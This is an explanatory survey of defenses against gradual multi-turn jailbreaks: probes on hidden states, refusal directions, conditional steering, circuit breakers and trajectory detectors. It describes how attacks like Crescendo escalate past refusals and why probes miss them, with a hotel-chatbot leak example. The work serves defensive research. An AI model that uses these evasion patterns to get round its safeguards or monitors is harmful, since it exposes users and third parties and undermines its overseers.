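# Hidden-State Probes and Triggered Steering Against Gradual Multi-Turn Jailbreaks

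## Gradual jailbreaks, hidden states and how a triggered defense works

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. In a gradual multi-turn jailbreak, the user spreads the harmful goal over several messages that each look harmless alone. In one proposed defense, a small classifier (a probe) monitors the numbers that the model computes internally during the conversation. When the probe detects signs that harmful intent is building up, the system alters some of those numbers, which is called steering, so that the model declines or changes the subject. It is unclear how reliably a probe can detect harm spread over several messages, or how steering late in a conversation affects the turns that follow.

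### Why scoring single messages fails

A hotel's chatbot must never reveal where a guest is staying. A user asks which floors the hotel renovated last year, then whether conference speakers usually get the suites on those floors, and then how many suites there are. The chatbot says there are two. The user then asks which one is free this week, and the chatbot's answer reveals that the conference speaker is in the other one.

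A filter that scores each message alone treats the conversation as four separate questions about a building. The last message is the harmful one, but it mentions no guest or speaker, and the word "them" has no meaning without the chatbot's previous reply. The intent therefore shows in how the messages relate to each other, and partly in text the user never wrote. Reading all four messages together helps, but a guest who simply wants a quiet suite near the conference could send the same four, so any detector has to work with evidence that is weak at every turn.

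*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, the standard test attack of this kind. The attack opens with a general question, refers back to the model's own replies and escalates in small steps toward something the model would refuse if asked outright. In the paper's manual tests, it worked on nearly every task against the chat systems of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.

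People can also find multi-turn jailbreaks without an algorithm. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced attackers and gave each of them half an hour per task, with no limit on the number of turns. Of the attacks that succeeded on HarmBench, a common list of harmful requests, 91.62 percent took more than one turn. Against one closed-source defended model, the attackers succeeded on 70.4 percent of the requests. The model's developers had reported a success rate of zero for automated attacks. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two results directly because the set-ups differ, but a gap that wide is hard to explain by set-up alone.

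### Hidden states and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a series of layers, and each layer adds its own values to the numbers. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model common in this literature, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states has 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

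Each layer does its work in two steps. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, with $x_i^{(l)}$ for the hidden state of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens, and the second step (MLP, a small neural network) processes the result for that token alone. The subscript $1{:}i$ means that token $i$ draws on every token before it, so the hidden state at the end of the hotel guest's fourth message depends on the first three messages and the chatbot's replies to them.

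To avoid recomputing every earlier token for each new one, the system stores two vectors per earlier token and layer, a key and a value, in the KV cache. Later tokens attend to these vectors. The cache can carry traces of steering from one reply into the next turns.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states from labeled examples. The simplest sort is linear: it multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and squashes the sum into a score between 0 and 1,

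$$p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

A linear probe draws one flat boundary through the space of hidden states, while nonlinear probes can draw curved or broken ones. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) used a small neural network, and *Latent Adversarial Detection* (Kulkarni, 2026) used an ensemble of 300 decision trees.

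A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples, which may not be intent. If all the harmful conversations concern weapons and all the harmless ones concern cooking, a probe that detects only the topic will score perfectly. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) pairs attacks with harmless conversations on the same topics to try to prevent this. Matching topics may not be enough, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a model's hidden states during a successful Crescendo attack can resemble those of a harmless exchange, which leaves little for a probe to detect.

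### The refusal direction

Steering needs a target direction, and Arditi and colleagues found one for refusal. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the hidden states at the template tokens between the instruction and the reply. For each layer and token position, they subtracted the mean harmless state from the mean harmful state to get a candidate vector. They kept the vector that best controlled refusal on a separate validation set while changing little else. This vector points along the refusal direction.

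Adding this vector to the hidden states made the models refuse harmless requests. One model, asked for three health benefits of yoga, declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. This shows how crude the method is, since the vector produced a refusal and the model then supplied a reason for it. Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open models of up to 72 billion parameters this way, so the effect isn't limited to one model.

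*AlphaSteer* (2025) describes a slightly different way to build the vector, which subtracts the mean over prompts the model answered from the mean over prompts it refused. For ordinary requests, the two methods should give nearly the same vector, since models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones. They differ on successful jailbreaks, which are harmful requests that the model answers.

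*Minionese* (2026) cites earlier research that found evidence for two separable directions inside the model, one for harmfulness at the end of the instruction and one for refusal at the tokens after it. A jailbreak may suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. This would help a triggered defense, because the probe could read the harmfulness direction and the steering could push along the refusal direction. It is a separate question whether the model still represents the request as harmful when it arrives in harmless-looking pieces.

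Treating refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal, from safety refusals to "I don't have that capability", and found a distinct direction for each. But steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. On that evidence, a better direction won't by itself protect harmless users from refusals, so the defense has to protect them by choosing when to steer.

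### Steering, and steering on a condition

The basic operation is one addition:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state at a chosen layer, $v$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ is a number that sets the steering strength, and $h'$ is the state that the model carries forward. The model's weights do not change. Steering has little effect if $\alpha$ is too small, and the text loses coherence if it is too large.

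Applied to every input, the addition produces a model that refuses almost everything. The remedy is to add $v$ only when a probe score passes a threshold $\theta$:

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } p(h) > \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Lee, Padhi and colleagues introduced this conditional form, which they called CAST, in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024). Their condition is simpler than a trained probe. They extract a second vector $c$, the condition vector, from the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, and measure the similarity between the current hidden state and its projection onto $c$. A search over the training data then picks the layer, the threshold and whether to steer above or below that threshold. For Hermes 2 Pro, the search picked layer 7 and steering when the similarity was below 0.048.

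Lee and colleagues tested the method on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that were not used to set it up. In Hermes 2 Pro, the refusal rate rose from 19.3 to 83.3 percent on harmful prompts and from 1.0 to 2.4 percent on harmless ones. In the smallest model, Qwen 1.5 Chat with 1.8 billion parameters, it rose from 45.8 to 90.7 percent on harmful prompts and from 0 to 2.2 percent on harmless ones. These are strong results for a method that requires no training. But every test item was a single prompt, and most of the harmful ones were openly harmful, whereas the hotel guest's "which of them is free" depends on earlier turns. CAST showed that a condition inside the model can switch steering on and off, but these tests did not measure how well the switch works in a conversation.

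### One turn of the defense

Suppose the hotel runs such a defense and the fourth message has just come in. The system appends the message to the stored conversation and runs the model over the new tokens. The probe reads the hidden state at a chosen layer at the last token of the user's message, before the model starts its reply. Kulkarni takes the reading at this point, and Yan and colleagues also make their decision before the reply exists. The defense therefore can't use whatever the reply would have revealed about the user's aim.

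Next, the system combines the new reading with whatever it kept from earlier turns, which may be nothing, the previous hidden states, or a running total of scores. A rule called the trigger then compares the result with a threshold. Below the threshold, the model answers as usual. Above it, the system adds $\alpha v$ at one or more layers as the model generates each token of its reply. In CAST, once the condition is met, the addition continues for the rest of that generation, so the model can't start with a refusal and then answer merely because the condition stopped holding partway through.

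Finally, the reply joins the conversation history, whether or not it was steered. The next user message and the next probe reading both depend on it. A refusal at turn four changes the hidden states at turn five, so the detector and the intervention are not independent.

Once steering has been triggered, the designer must also decide what happens on the next turn. The system can run the whole check again, or it can keep steering until some release condition is met, which is called latched steering. *THRD* (2026), a multi-turn defense that refuses instead of steering, takes the strictest option by refusing every turn after the first refusal without further evaluation, on the reasoning that new evaluations would only give an attacker more chances to get through. However, this means that a single false alarm ends the conversation for a harmless user.

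### Three meanings of "accumulation"

Almost every paper on multi-turn detection describes its method as accumulating something. Some apparent contradictions between the papers arise because the methods do not all accumulate the same thing.

*Accumulated context* means that the detector receives earlier turns together with the current one. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) varies the amount of context directly, using a detector that scores a window of one user message, several, or the whole history. This detector reads gradients, the changes to the model's parameters that would make a compliant reply more likely, instead of hidden states. A hidden-state probe gets some accumulated context automatically. As long as the model has processed the full conversation, attention has already mixed the earlier turns into the state that the probe reads,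 so even a snapshot probe, which looks at only one turn, has access to information from earlier ones. Detectors also differ in what the context includes. Sheta and colleagues keep the user's messages but drop the model's replies. In the hotel example, this would remove the word "two", which the final question depends on.

*Accumulated drift* is a distance. Write $v_t$ for the hidden state at turn $t$ (a state here, not a steering vector). Kulkarni adds up how far it has moved from turn to turn:

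$$C_t = \sum_{i=2}^{t} \lVert v_i - v_{i-1} \rVert$$

If the state moves three units away and then three units back, the drift is six, even though the state is back where it started. Drift adds up every movement, so it can never fall. Kulkarni proposes that an attack passes through phases (trust-building, a pivot, escalation) and that each change of phase moves the state, so attacks produce more drift than harmless chats. A trajectory probe uses such movement features alongside the current state. However, drift also grows large when a harmless user jumps from recipes to tax law to poetry, or talks for a long time.

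*Accumulated score* is a running total of risk. Each turn gets its own score first, and only then does the system add the scores up. Yan and colleagues use a classical method from industrial quality control, the cumulative sum or CUSUM:

$$G_t = \max(0,\; G_{t-1} + \Lambda_t - \kappa), \qquad G_0 = 0$$

$\Lambda_t$ is the risk score of turn $t$ on a logarithmic scale, and $\kappa$ is its average in harmless conversations. The alarm sounds when $G_t$ reaches a limit $A$. Suppose the limit is 2.5 and four turns exceed the harmless average by 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9. The total rises from 0.6 to 1.3, 1.9 and then 2.8, so the alarm sounds at the fourth turn. A rule that required a single turn to exceed the average by more than 1.0 would not have triggered. Unlike drift, this total falls when later turns score below the harmless average. Because it cannot drop below zero, an attacker can't open with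 twenty pleasant messages to offset the risky turns that follow. Other schemes also take the pattern of scores into account. For example, *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) adds a bonus when the scores rise strictly over three or more turns.

A result about one of these quantities is little evidence about the other two. For instance, evidence that longer windows blur the signal concerns accumulated context, so it doesn't settle whether adding up short-window scores would help. But like the scores it is built from, an accumulated score can't reveal an attack if the hidden states at every turn look no riskier than average.

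### Measures of success and failure

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that end in a harmful answer. It depends on who judges the answer and what counts as an attempt. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that automated judges' definition of success did not always match their own, and they carried out five attacks by hand for their close analysis. Sheta and colleagues report a rate of 74.5 percent for Crescendo (149 of 200 objectives), but the other 51 runs broke off for technical reasons, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the model resisted the attack.

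The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags. An item can be a turn or a whole conversation, and the choice greatly affects the rate. If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless turns and the errors are independent, a harmless ten-turn conversation has a 9.6 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Kulkarni's detector, for example, flags the whole conversation as soon as any one turn passes the threshold.

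The false-positive rate and detection rate depend on the threshold, but ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and anything below 0.5 means attacks tend to score as less suspicious than harmless conversations. Because ROC-AUC doesn't measure performance at any single threshold, a high value doesn't guarantee that a particular threshold will work well on new traffic.

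Yan and colleagues also measure early warning with the detection lead, the number of turns from the first alarm to the first reply that their judges consider harmful. A lead of zero or less means there was less than one full turn of warning.

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. It depends on the whole system, not just on the detector's false-positive rate. A false alarm causes an over-refusal only if the steering turns the reply into a refusal, and a cautious model can refuse a harmless request even when the detector raises no alarm.

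### Replayed conversations, live attacks and the data sets

In a replayed conversation, researchers feed the model a prewritten dialogue, including replies that the model did not produce. In a live attack, the attacker (a person or another language model) reads each reply and chooses the next message based on it. Russinovich and colleagues pointed out early on that Crescendo is hard to turn into a fixed data set because each step depends on the particular model's last reply.

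Replay takes little effort and is repeatable, and it may be good enough for testing a probe, but it is a much weaker test of steering. If the defense makes the hotel chatbot decline at turn three, the scripted turn four will still ask "which of them is free", as if the chatbot had answered. A live attacker would rephrase, or retract the refused message and try another. Bullwinkel and colleagues allowed up to ten such retractions in their automated attacks. A defense that stores its running score with the conversation could lose its evidence with each retraction.

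Three data sets recur in this literature:

- MHJ (Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks) is the collection of successful attacks by Li and colleagues: 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations, with the models' replies redacted.
- WildChat holds one million conversations with ChatGPT, and over 2.5 million turns, which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, collected from users who agreed to share them in return for free access.
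- *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) contains one million conversations between people and 25 language models, from April to August 2023, with an automatic moderation result for every message.

The first set supplies attacks and the other two supply ordinary traffic, though both of those also contain adversarial prompts. Sheta and colleagues found jailbreak templates in the WildChat sample they used as harmless data. A later and larger WildChat release runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge, irregular spikes in daily volume toward the end of the period and excludes data from September 2024 onward. The LMSYS conversations come from a site where people try out and compare models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) finds that adversarial and explicit prompts appear near the start of such sessions.

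Differences in conversation length can also inflate a detector's results. An MHJ attack has on average more than five user messages, while a WildChat conversation has about two and a half turns. A detector could separate the two sets fairly well by counting turns, so Sheta and colleagues drew a WildChat sample with the same spread of lengths as the attacks. Resampling can't fix a limitation of the LMSYS labels. The moderation tool judged each message separately, so a conversation like the one at the hotel would be labeled harmless.

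## What happens to hidden states during a gradual attack

A triggered defense works only if hidden states differ between an attack and a harmless conversation before the harmful reply appears. In work presented at a machine-learning workshop in July 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues looked for this difference in successful Crescendo attacks on the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of it with a defense known as circuit breakers. The more of the conversation they included, the more harmless their probe rated the model's harmful answer.

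### Circuit breakers

Most safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried instead to change what happens inside the model once a harmful answer is under way. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on two sets of examples. On harmful answers, the training penalized the copy when its hidden states pointed the same way as the original model's:

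$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\text{original}},\, h_{\text{copy}})\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the penalty disappears once the states are at right angles. On the other examples, called the retain set, the training penalized any distance between the copy's states and the original's. The retain set contained ordinary instructional conversations, harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake and, for Llama 3, proper refusals. The trained model behaves normally until it starts a harmful answer, then breaks off into a refusal or gibberish.

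Circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 38.1 to 3.8 percent across ten test settings (nine attacks and plain harmful requests). Zou and colleagues limit this claim to single-turn conversations.

The same paper tested a probe as an alternative. A small neural network read the hidden state at every token of the answer, and if it flagged any token, the system replaced the answer with a refusal. Across five of the settings, the average attack success rate fell from 32.6 percent to 6.8 percent with the probe and 3.1 percent with circuit breakers. Each defense refused 6.2 percent of ordinary WildChat requests, up from 2.2 percent for the unprotected model. The hidden states of the answer were therefore usable for detecting single-turn attacks, at least when attackers did not know about the probe.

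### The same answer with more and less history

Bullwinkel and colleagues first checked whether circuit breakers also stop Crescendo. For each of ten harmful objectives, they ran 20 automated attacks on the original model and 20 on a model with circuit breakers. The attacks succeeded 64.2 percent of the time on the original model and 54.2 percent on the one with circuit breakers. The benefit varied widely between objectives. Success fell from 55.6 to 7.1 percent for Molotov cocktail instructions, but rose from 52.9 to 62.5 percent for converting a firearm to automatic fire, though a rise that small could be chance. With 20 runs, each objective's rate should be a multiple of 5 percent, but most aren't, so some runs must be missing from the counts.

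They then trained a probe for each model, using the same network design as Zou and colleagues. The training data came from 2,400 single-turn exchanges in the circuit-breaker set and 2,400 in the retain set. Each answer token was one example, and the probe learned to predict from the token's hidden state which set the token came from. On test tokens, accuracy was 0.997 for the original model and 0.999 for the circuit-breaker model. These figures probably overstate the probes' accuracy, because the researchers split the data at random by token, so tokens from one answer could end up in both the training set and the test set.

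The main experiment kept the final answers of the five hand-made attacks fixed, word for word, and varied how much of the conversation came before them. With $k = 1$, the model received only the last user message and the answer. With $k = 2$, it also received the previous message and reply, and so on up to the whole conversation. In the hotel example, $k = 1$ would be the question about which suite is free and the chatbot's answer, and $k = 2$ would add the exchange about how many suites there are. Since the answer's tokens stay the same, any change in the probe's reading has to come from the history.

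For both models, the probe tended to classify fewer of these tokens as harmful as $k$ grew, usually with a sharp drop between one turn and two. The firearm attack didn't show this sharp drop, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the harmful training examples may not have covered that kind of request. With the full conversation in place, the answers lay closer to the harmless training examples than to the harmful ones. When the researchers kept the same answers but replaced the history with a direct request for the same thing, the probe classified a considerably larger share of the tokens as harmful.

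To test whether the turn structure mattered, they pasted the whole history into a single user message, which removed the markers showing which text the model wrote. The readings were nearly identical, and the circuit-breaker model still produced a harmful answer in four of the five cases, refusing only the firearm request. The effect therefore seems to come from the content of the earlier text, and hardly at all from who appears to have written it.

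To test whether the model's own replies mattered, the researchers masked them so that the final answer could not draw on them. In the methamphetamine attack, masking raised the share of tokens that the probe called harmful, so the earlier replies had been making the answer look more harmless. In other attacks, masking changed little, presumably because the user's messages had most of the influence. A detector that discards the model's replies would therefore lose important context in some attacks and almost none in others.

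Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest a possible reason Crescendo works. Each message lacks openly harmful context, so the hidden states stay in a region associated with harmless requests, and the model complies. By the last turn, the conversation contains everything the harmful answer requires, but the states still resemble those for harmless requests. The experiment can't confirm this explanation because the close analysis covered only successful attacks. If the states in failed attacks look the same, they don't explain why the other attacks succeeded.

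### What the probe may have measured

The evidence comes from only five conversations, one attack method and one family of models. A more basic concern is that a long history of any kind might shift the probe's readings, because the probe was trained only on answers to single prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test whether the readings change when a harmless, unrelated conversation comes before the same answer. They acknowledge that the probe may have picked up some difference between its training data and Crescendo conversations other than harmfulness.

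Other work on probes supports this doubt. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious prompts were more than 98 percent accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other data sets. It concluded that the probes had learned superficial patterns.

A probe that measures the right thing at the start of a conversation may measure something else later. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to general yes/no questions, with little or no conversation before them. They then gave the model conversations in which it takes on a role. In one, it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Answers to general science questions roughly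 kept their positions along the direction, but the positions of answers to questions about chakras reversed, so that false answers landed on the "true" side.

Lampinen and colleagues found that replaying a prewritten script had much the same effect as holding a similar conversation with the model directly. Science-fiction stories had far less effect than conversations in which the model played a part, and the smallest Gemma model tested changed little. They did not study harmfulness, but a direction for ethical and unethical answers also reversed after the user declared an "opposite day" and a few reversed answers followed. If harmfulness behaves the same way, a probe fitted to single prompts would be least reliable on the subject the attacker is steering the conversation toward.

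### Readings at the user's message

Bullwinkel and colleagues read hidden states from the model's answer, but a triggered defense has to read them at the user's latest message. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, read them at the end of that message and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They attacked Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with three automated methods: Crescendo; ActorAttack, which approaches the harmful goal through a network of fictional characters; and X-Teaming, in which several cooperating agents plan and carry out an attack.

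For training, the researchers took 100 harmful goals and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, and generated attacks for the harmful goals and ordinary conversations for the others. They used the difference between the two groups' mean hidden states at the final user message as a multi-turn harmfulness direction. They computed a single-turn direction from the same goals, each presented as one prompt. Then they tested how well each direction separated attacks from harmless conversations on 100 new goals.

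Separation was weak in the early turns and much stronger in the middle and late ones, most clearly for Crescendo and ActorAttack. The multi-turn direction worked better than the single-turn one. Separation was best when the model had the full conversation and generally got worse when the researchers removed the history or pasted everything into one message. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks do not succeed by suppressing the model's internal representation of harm.

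Both findings can be true, because the two studies measured different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured which side of a fixed boundary the hidden states fall on, while Husieva and Alvarez measured whether attacks score higher than harmless conversations. Suppose a probe flags anything above 0.5, and that late in a conversation attacks score about 0.3 and harmless chats about 0.1. The probe flags neither group, but its scores separate them perfectly, so lowering the threshold to 0.2 would catch the attacks without flagging the harmless chats.

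The more hopeful result calls for caution, though, because the harmful and harmless goals were matched by topic in training but not in testing. The harmful test goals included explosives and financial fraud, while the harmless ones included how to roast a turkey and who sits on the Supreme Court. A conversation's topic becomes clearer as it nears its goal, so some of the growing separation may reflect topic rather than harm. Husieva and Alvarez also suggest that the later messages may be more openly harmful, in which case a text filter might catch them too.

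The directions also differed between attack methods. Those for Crescendo and ActorAttack were the most similar, while those for X-Teaming were largely different. A direction from one method usually worked less well on another, which matters because a defender doesn't know in advance which method an attacker will use.

Directions fitted to single prompts can also be misleading at the user's message. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) examined an attack that puts invented exchanges, in which the model complies, before the harmful request. The paper fitted its axes to isolated prompts, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did with their probes. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the hidden states for the request lay on the harmful side after one invented exchange. They moved steadily as more exchanges were added, and after sixteen they lay entirely on the harmless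 side, even though the request had not changed.

*TrajGuard* (2026), which monitors hidden states while the model writes, reports that the states often overlapped with the harmless region at the end of a jailbreak prompt, then drifted toward the harmful region as the answer progressed. In the Crescendo attacks, by contrast, the answer looked mostly harmless. A probe's result therefore depends on the training data, the kind of attack, and where the hidden states are read.

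### Harmful meaning without a refusal

Husieva and Alvarez also found that their harmfulness directions were only weakly aligned with their stand-in for refusal, the direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones. This would fit a model that represents the harm and answers anyway, but their analysis is purely correlational. In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) changed hidden states directly to test the effect on refusal, in a simpler setting than a gradual attack.

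The first experiments tested image generators. The test of gpt-image-2 used 300 requests for pictures of signs with harmful messages, chosen because the model had failed to return a picture in a first run. On a second try, it returned one in 16.3 percent of cases. When the sign instead showed the message as a question followed by a check mark, it returned one in 43.3 percent of cases, and nearly all of those pictures still endorsed the original message.

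Xu and colleagues had no access to the inside of that system, so they switched to an open model, Qwen3.5-VL-27B, and to text. They presented each proposition as a statement, as a question, and as a question followed by "Yes". Across 108 such sets, the model refused 29.6 percent of the statements, 8.3 percent of the questions and 19.4 percent of the affirmed questions. These tests did not involve long conversations, but a gradual attacker similarly leaves out part of the meaning at first and supplies it later.

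Xu and colleagues used Arditi and colleagues' method to build a refusal direction, then measured how far the hidden states lay along it. Turning the statement into a question lowered this measure in 99 of 105 additional samples. Adding "Yes" restored the statement's meaning but recovered only 63 percent of the drop.

To test whether the missing part matters, they used 13 cases in which the model refused the statement but neither of the other two forms. Write $z(P)$ for the hidden states of the statement at layer 52 of 64, over the last 21 tokens of the prompt, and $z(QA)$ for those of the affirmed question. The difference between them is

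$$m = z(P) - z(QA).$$

Adding $m$ to the affirmed question's hidden states replaces them with the statement's, and this made the model refuse in 12 of the 13 cases. Xu and colleagues then split $m$ into two parts. The part along the line between the statement and the plain question restored refusal in 11 cases, and the remainder restored it in none. When they removed the refusal direction from the first part, it restored refusal in only 1 case.

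Adding that same part to the plain question, without the "Yes", produced no refusals. The plain question started with a lower refusal readout, so the same push didn't raise it enough for the model to refuse. When Xu and colleagues added an extra push along the refusal direction, the model refused in 11 of the 13 cases. With an extra push of equal size in a random direction, it refused in 1. In these cases at least, the refusal direction affected whether the model refused.

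Each of these corrections was made for one prompt, and a defense could do this only if it already had the openly harmful version. A single vector averaged over the 13 cases worked fairly well instead. It restored refusal in 11 of 15 new cases, but it also made the model refuse 2 of 26 harmless prompts it had been answering. These samples are small and selected, so the rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for ordinary use.

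The results also bear on what a trigger should measure. If the model answers because its refusal readout is low, a probe along the refusal direction will tend to miss exactly the requests that get through. A classifier can also separate attacks from harmless conversations very well without detecting anything that affects whether the model answers. Xu and colleagues could distinguish the three forms almost perfectly from the hidden states at every layer, including the first, but a direction for refusal became highly accurate only about halfway through the model.

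### How much of the history an attack needs

Earlier turns clearly affect the hidden states, but an attack may not need all of them to succeed. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested this by deleting them. They took a finished attack, dropped the earliest user messages and ran the rest unchanged in a new conversation, in which the target model wrote new replies. The effective horizon is the smallest number of final messages that recovers the original result:

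$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min\{\,k : \tilde{v}_{j,k} \ge v_j - \epsilon\,\}$$

Here $v_j$ is a judge's score for the original attack at turn $j$, $\tilde{v}_{j,k}$ is the score after running only the last $k$ messages up to that turn, and $\epsilon$ is the loss that the researchers tolerate. A ratio $H_{\text{eff}}/j$ of 1 means that the attack needs its whole history.

The ratio was measured for successful attacks of up to five turns. X-Teaming attacked Llama 3.3 70B, and TROJail, which trains a small model as the attacker, attacked Llama 3.1 8B. For two-turn attacks, the average ratio was 0.73 with X-Teaming and 0.68 with TROJail. A two-turn attack can only have a ratio of 0.5 or 1, so these averages mean the last message alone was enough in about 54 percent of the X-Teaming attacks and 64 percent of the TROJail attacks. In a larger test of 111 successful five-turn X-Teaming attacks, the average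 ratio was 0.51, or about two and a half messages out of five.

The early turns may still have been necessary to find the attack, since the attacker used the model's replies to decide what to ask next. The measured sequence may also be too short, because the method accepts the shortest sequence that succeeds, and a model's replies vary from run to run, so a short sequence can succeed by luck. Wei and colleagues note that repeated replays would give more robust estimates.

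Crescendo was not measured, and the result may not hold for it because its messages rely on the model's earlier replies. Messages from X-Teaming and TROJail evidently include more of their own context.

For attacks like these, a detector that covers only the last few turns may have most of the relevant evidence. The sharp change that Bullwinkel and colleagues found after adding a single earlier turn also supports this. This pattern is less favorable for a trajectory probe, because some of the movement in the early turns may come from the attacker's search for a working sequence, and an attacker who already has that sequence can leave those turns out.

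### Two hypotheses about detection

The hidden states in a successful gradual attack may look harmless at every turn. If so, a probe trained on single prompts would never flag the attack, even if the system added up its scores. Readings from Crescendo answers and many-shot prompts support this hypothesis for probes and axes fitted to single prompts. The hidden states may still differ from those of harmless conversations, since the readings show only that such a probe can miss the difference.

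The other hypothesis is that a detector can pick up the movement between turns even when each separate state looks harmless. Several trained detectors use trajectory features for this reason. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) adds up the movement along a safety-related direction, so that several small steps can trigger the same alarm as one large step. Harmless conversations also drift, and their drift accumulates too, so the method first has to remove it.

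The growing separation that Husieva and Alvarez found is compatible with this second idea but doesn't establish it. They measured the state at each stage, not the steps between stages, so a snapshot probe trained on whole conversations might do as well as a trajectory probe. To find out whether tracking movement improves detection, researchers have to train both kinds of probe on the same conversations and compare them.

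## Detectors trained on staged conversations

Kulkarni tested two versions of Latent Adversarial Detection (LAD), a detector from April 2026: a snapshot probe and a trajectory probe, which added five measures of movement. On conversations run through Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the five measures raised the share of attacks detected from 76.2 to 93.8 percent, with false alarms on 3.5 percent of harmless conversations. Some of the gain may come from conversation length, and another language model wrote all of the conversations.

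### Five measures of movement

At each user message, LAD runs the model over the whole conversation so far and records the hidden state of the last token at one layer. The choice of layer changed accuracy by less than 1.2 percentage points. This gives one vector per user turn, $v_1, v_2, \ldots$, and LAD computes five features from them. One is the accumulated drift $C_t$, the sum of all the step lengths so far. The other four are:

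$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{step length} &= \lVert v_t - v_{t-1} \rVert \\
\text{cosine} &= \frac{v_t \cdot v_{t-1}}{\lVert v_t \rVert \, \lVert v_{t-1} \rVert} \\
\text{acceleration} &= \lVert v_t - v_{t-1} \rVert - \lVert v_{t-1} - v_{t-2} \rVert \\
\text{mean drift} &= \frac{C_t}{t-1}
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose a hidden state had two numbers instead of several thousand, and three turns of an attack gave the states (1, 0), (4, 4) and (4, 10). The first step goes 3 across and 4 up, so its length is 5. The second goes straight up, so its length is 6. At the third turn, the accumulated drift is therefore 5 + 6 = 11, the mean drift is 11/2 = 5.5 and the acceleration is 6 − 5 = 1. The cosine between the last two states is about 0.92, so they point in similar directions.

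A harmless conversation of 13 turns with steps of length 1 has an accumulated drift of 12, which is more than the attack's only because the conversation is longer. Its mean drift is 1, compared with 5.5 for the attack, so a classifier that has both features can correct for length.

The classifier can also use conversation length as a shortcut. Dividing the accumulated drift by the mean drift gives the number of steps so far, which in the attack is 11 / 5.5 = 2. Kulkarni removed the turn number from the features because detection improved without it, but a classifier can still recover it from the remaining features.

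The classifier is XGBoost, a standard method that builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the earlier trees' errors. For Gemma, the input is the 5,376 numbers of the hidden state plus the five features. The classifier gives each user turn a probability of being adversarial, and LAD flags the conversation if any turn exceeds 0.5.

### Scripted attacks and three labels

Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, wrote 1,125 conversations for training and 797 for testing. The attack conversations followed six patterns, such as building trust first or splitting a harmful plan into separate questions. The harmless conversations covered many of the same subjects, including power grid security and the plot of a thriller about hacking, so that a detector couldn't tell the two kinds apart by topic alone.

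The same model labeled each turn as benign, pivoting or adversarial. A pivoting turn steers toward the harmful goal without openly asking for anything harmful. In one sample attack, the user starts with benign questions about cloud providers and their security. The user then pivots by asking how monitoring tools detect suspicious activity and how someone could avoid setting them off. After that, the user makes an adversarial request for a way to quietly test a system's resilience.

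Using three labels greatly reduced false alarms. When Kulkarni gave every turn of an attack the same "attack" label, the detector caught all the synthetic attacks but also flagged 50 to 59 percent of the harmless conversations, depending on the model. With the three labels, it flagged 0.5 to 2 percent. This is probably because most attacks open with ordinary questions, and a classifier that learns to treat those questions as signs of an attack will also find them in harmless conversations.

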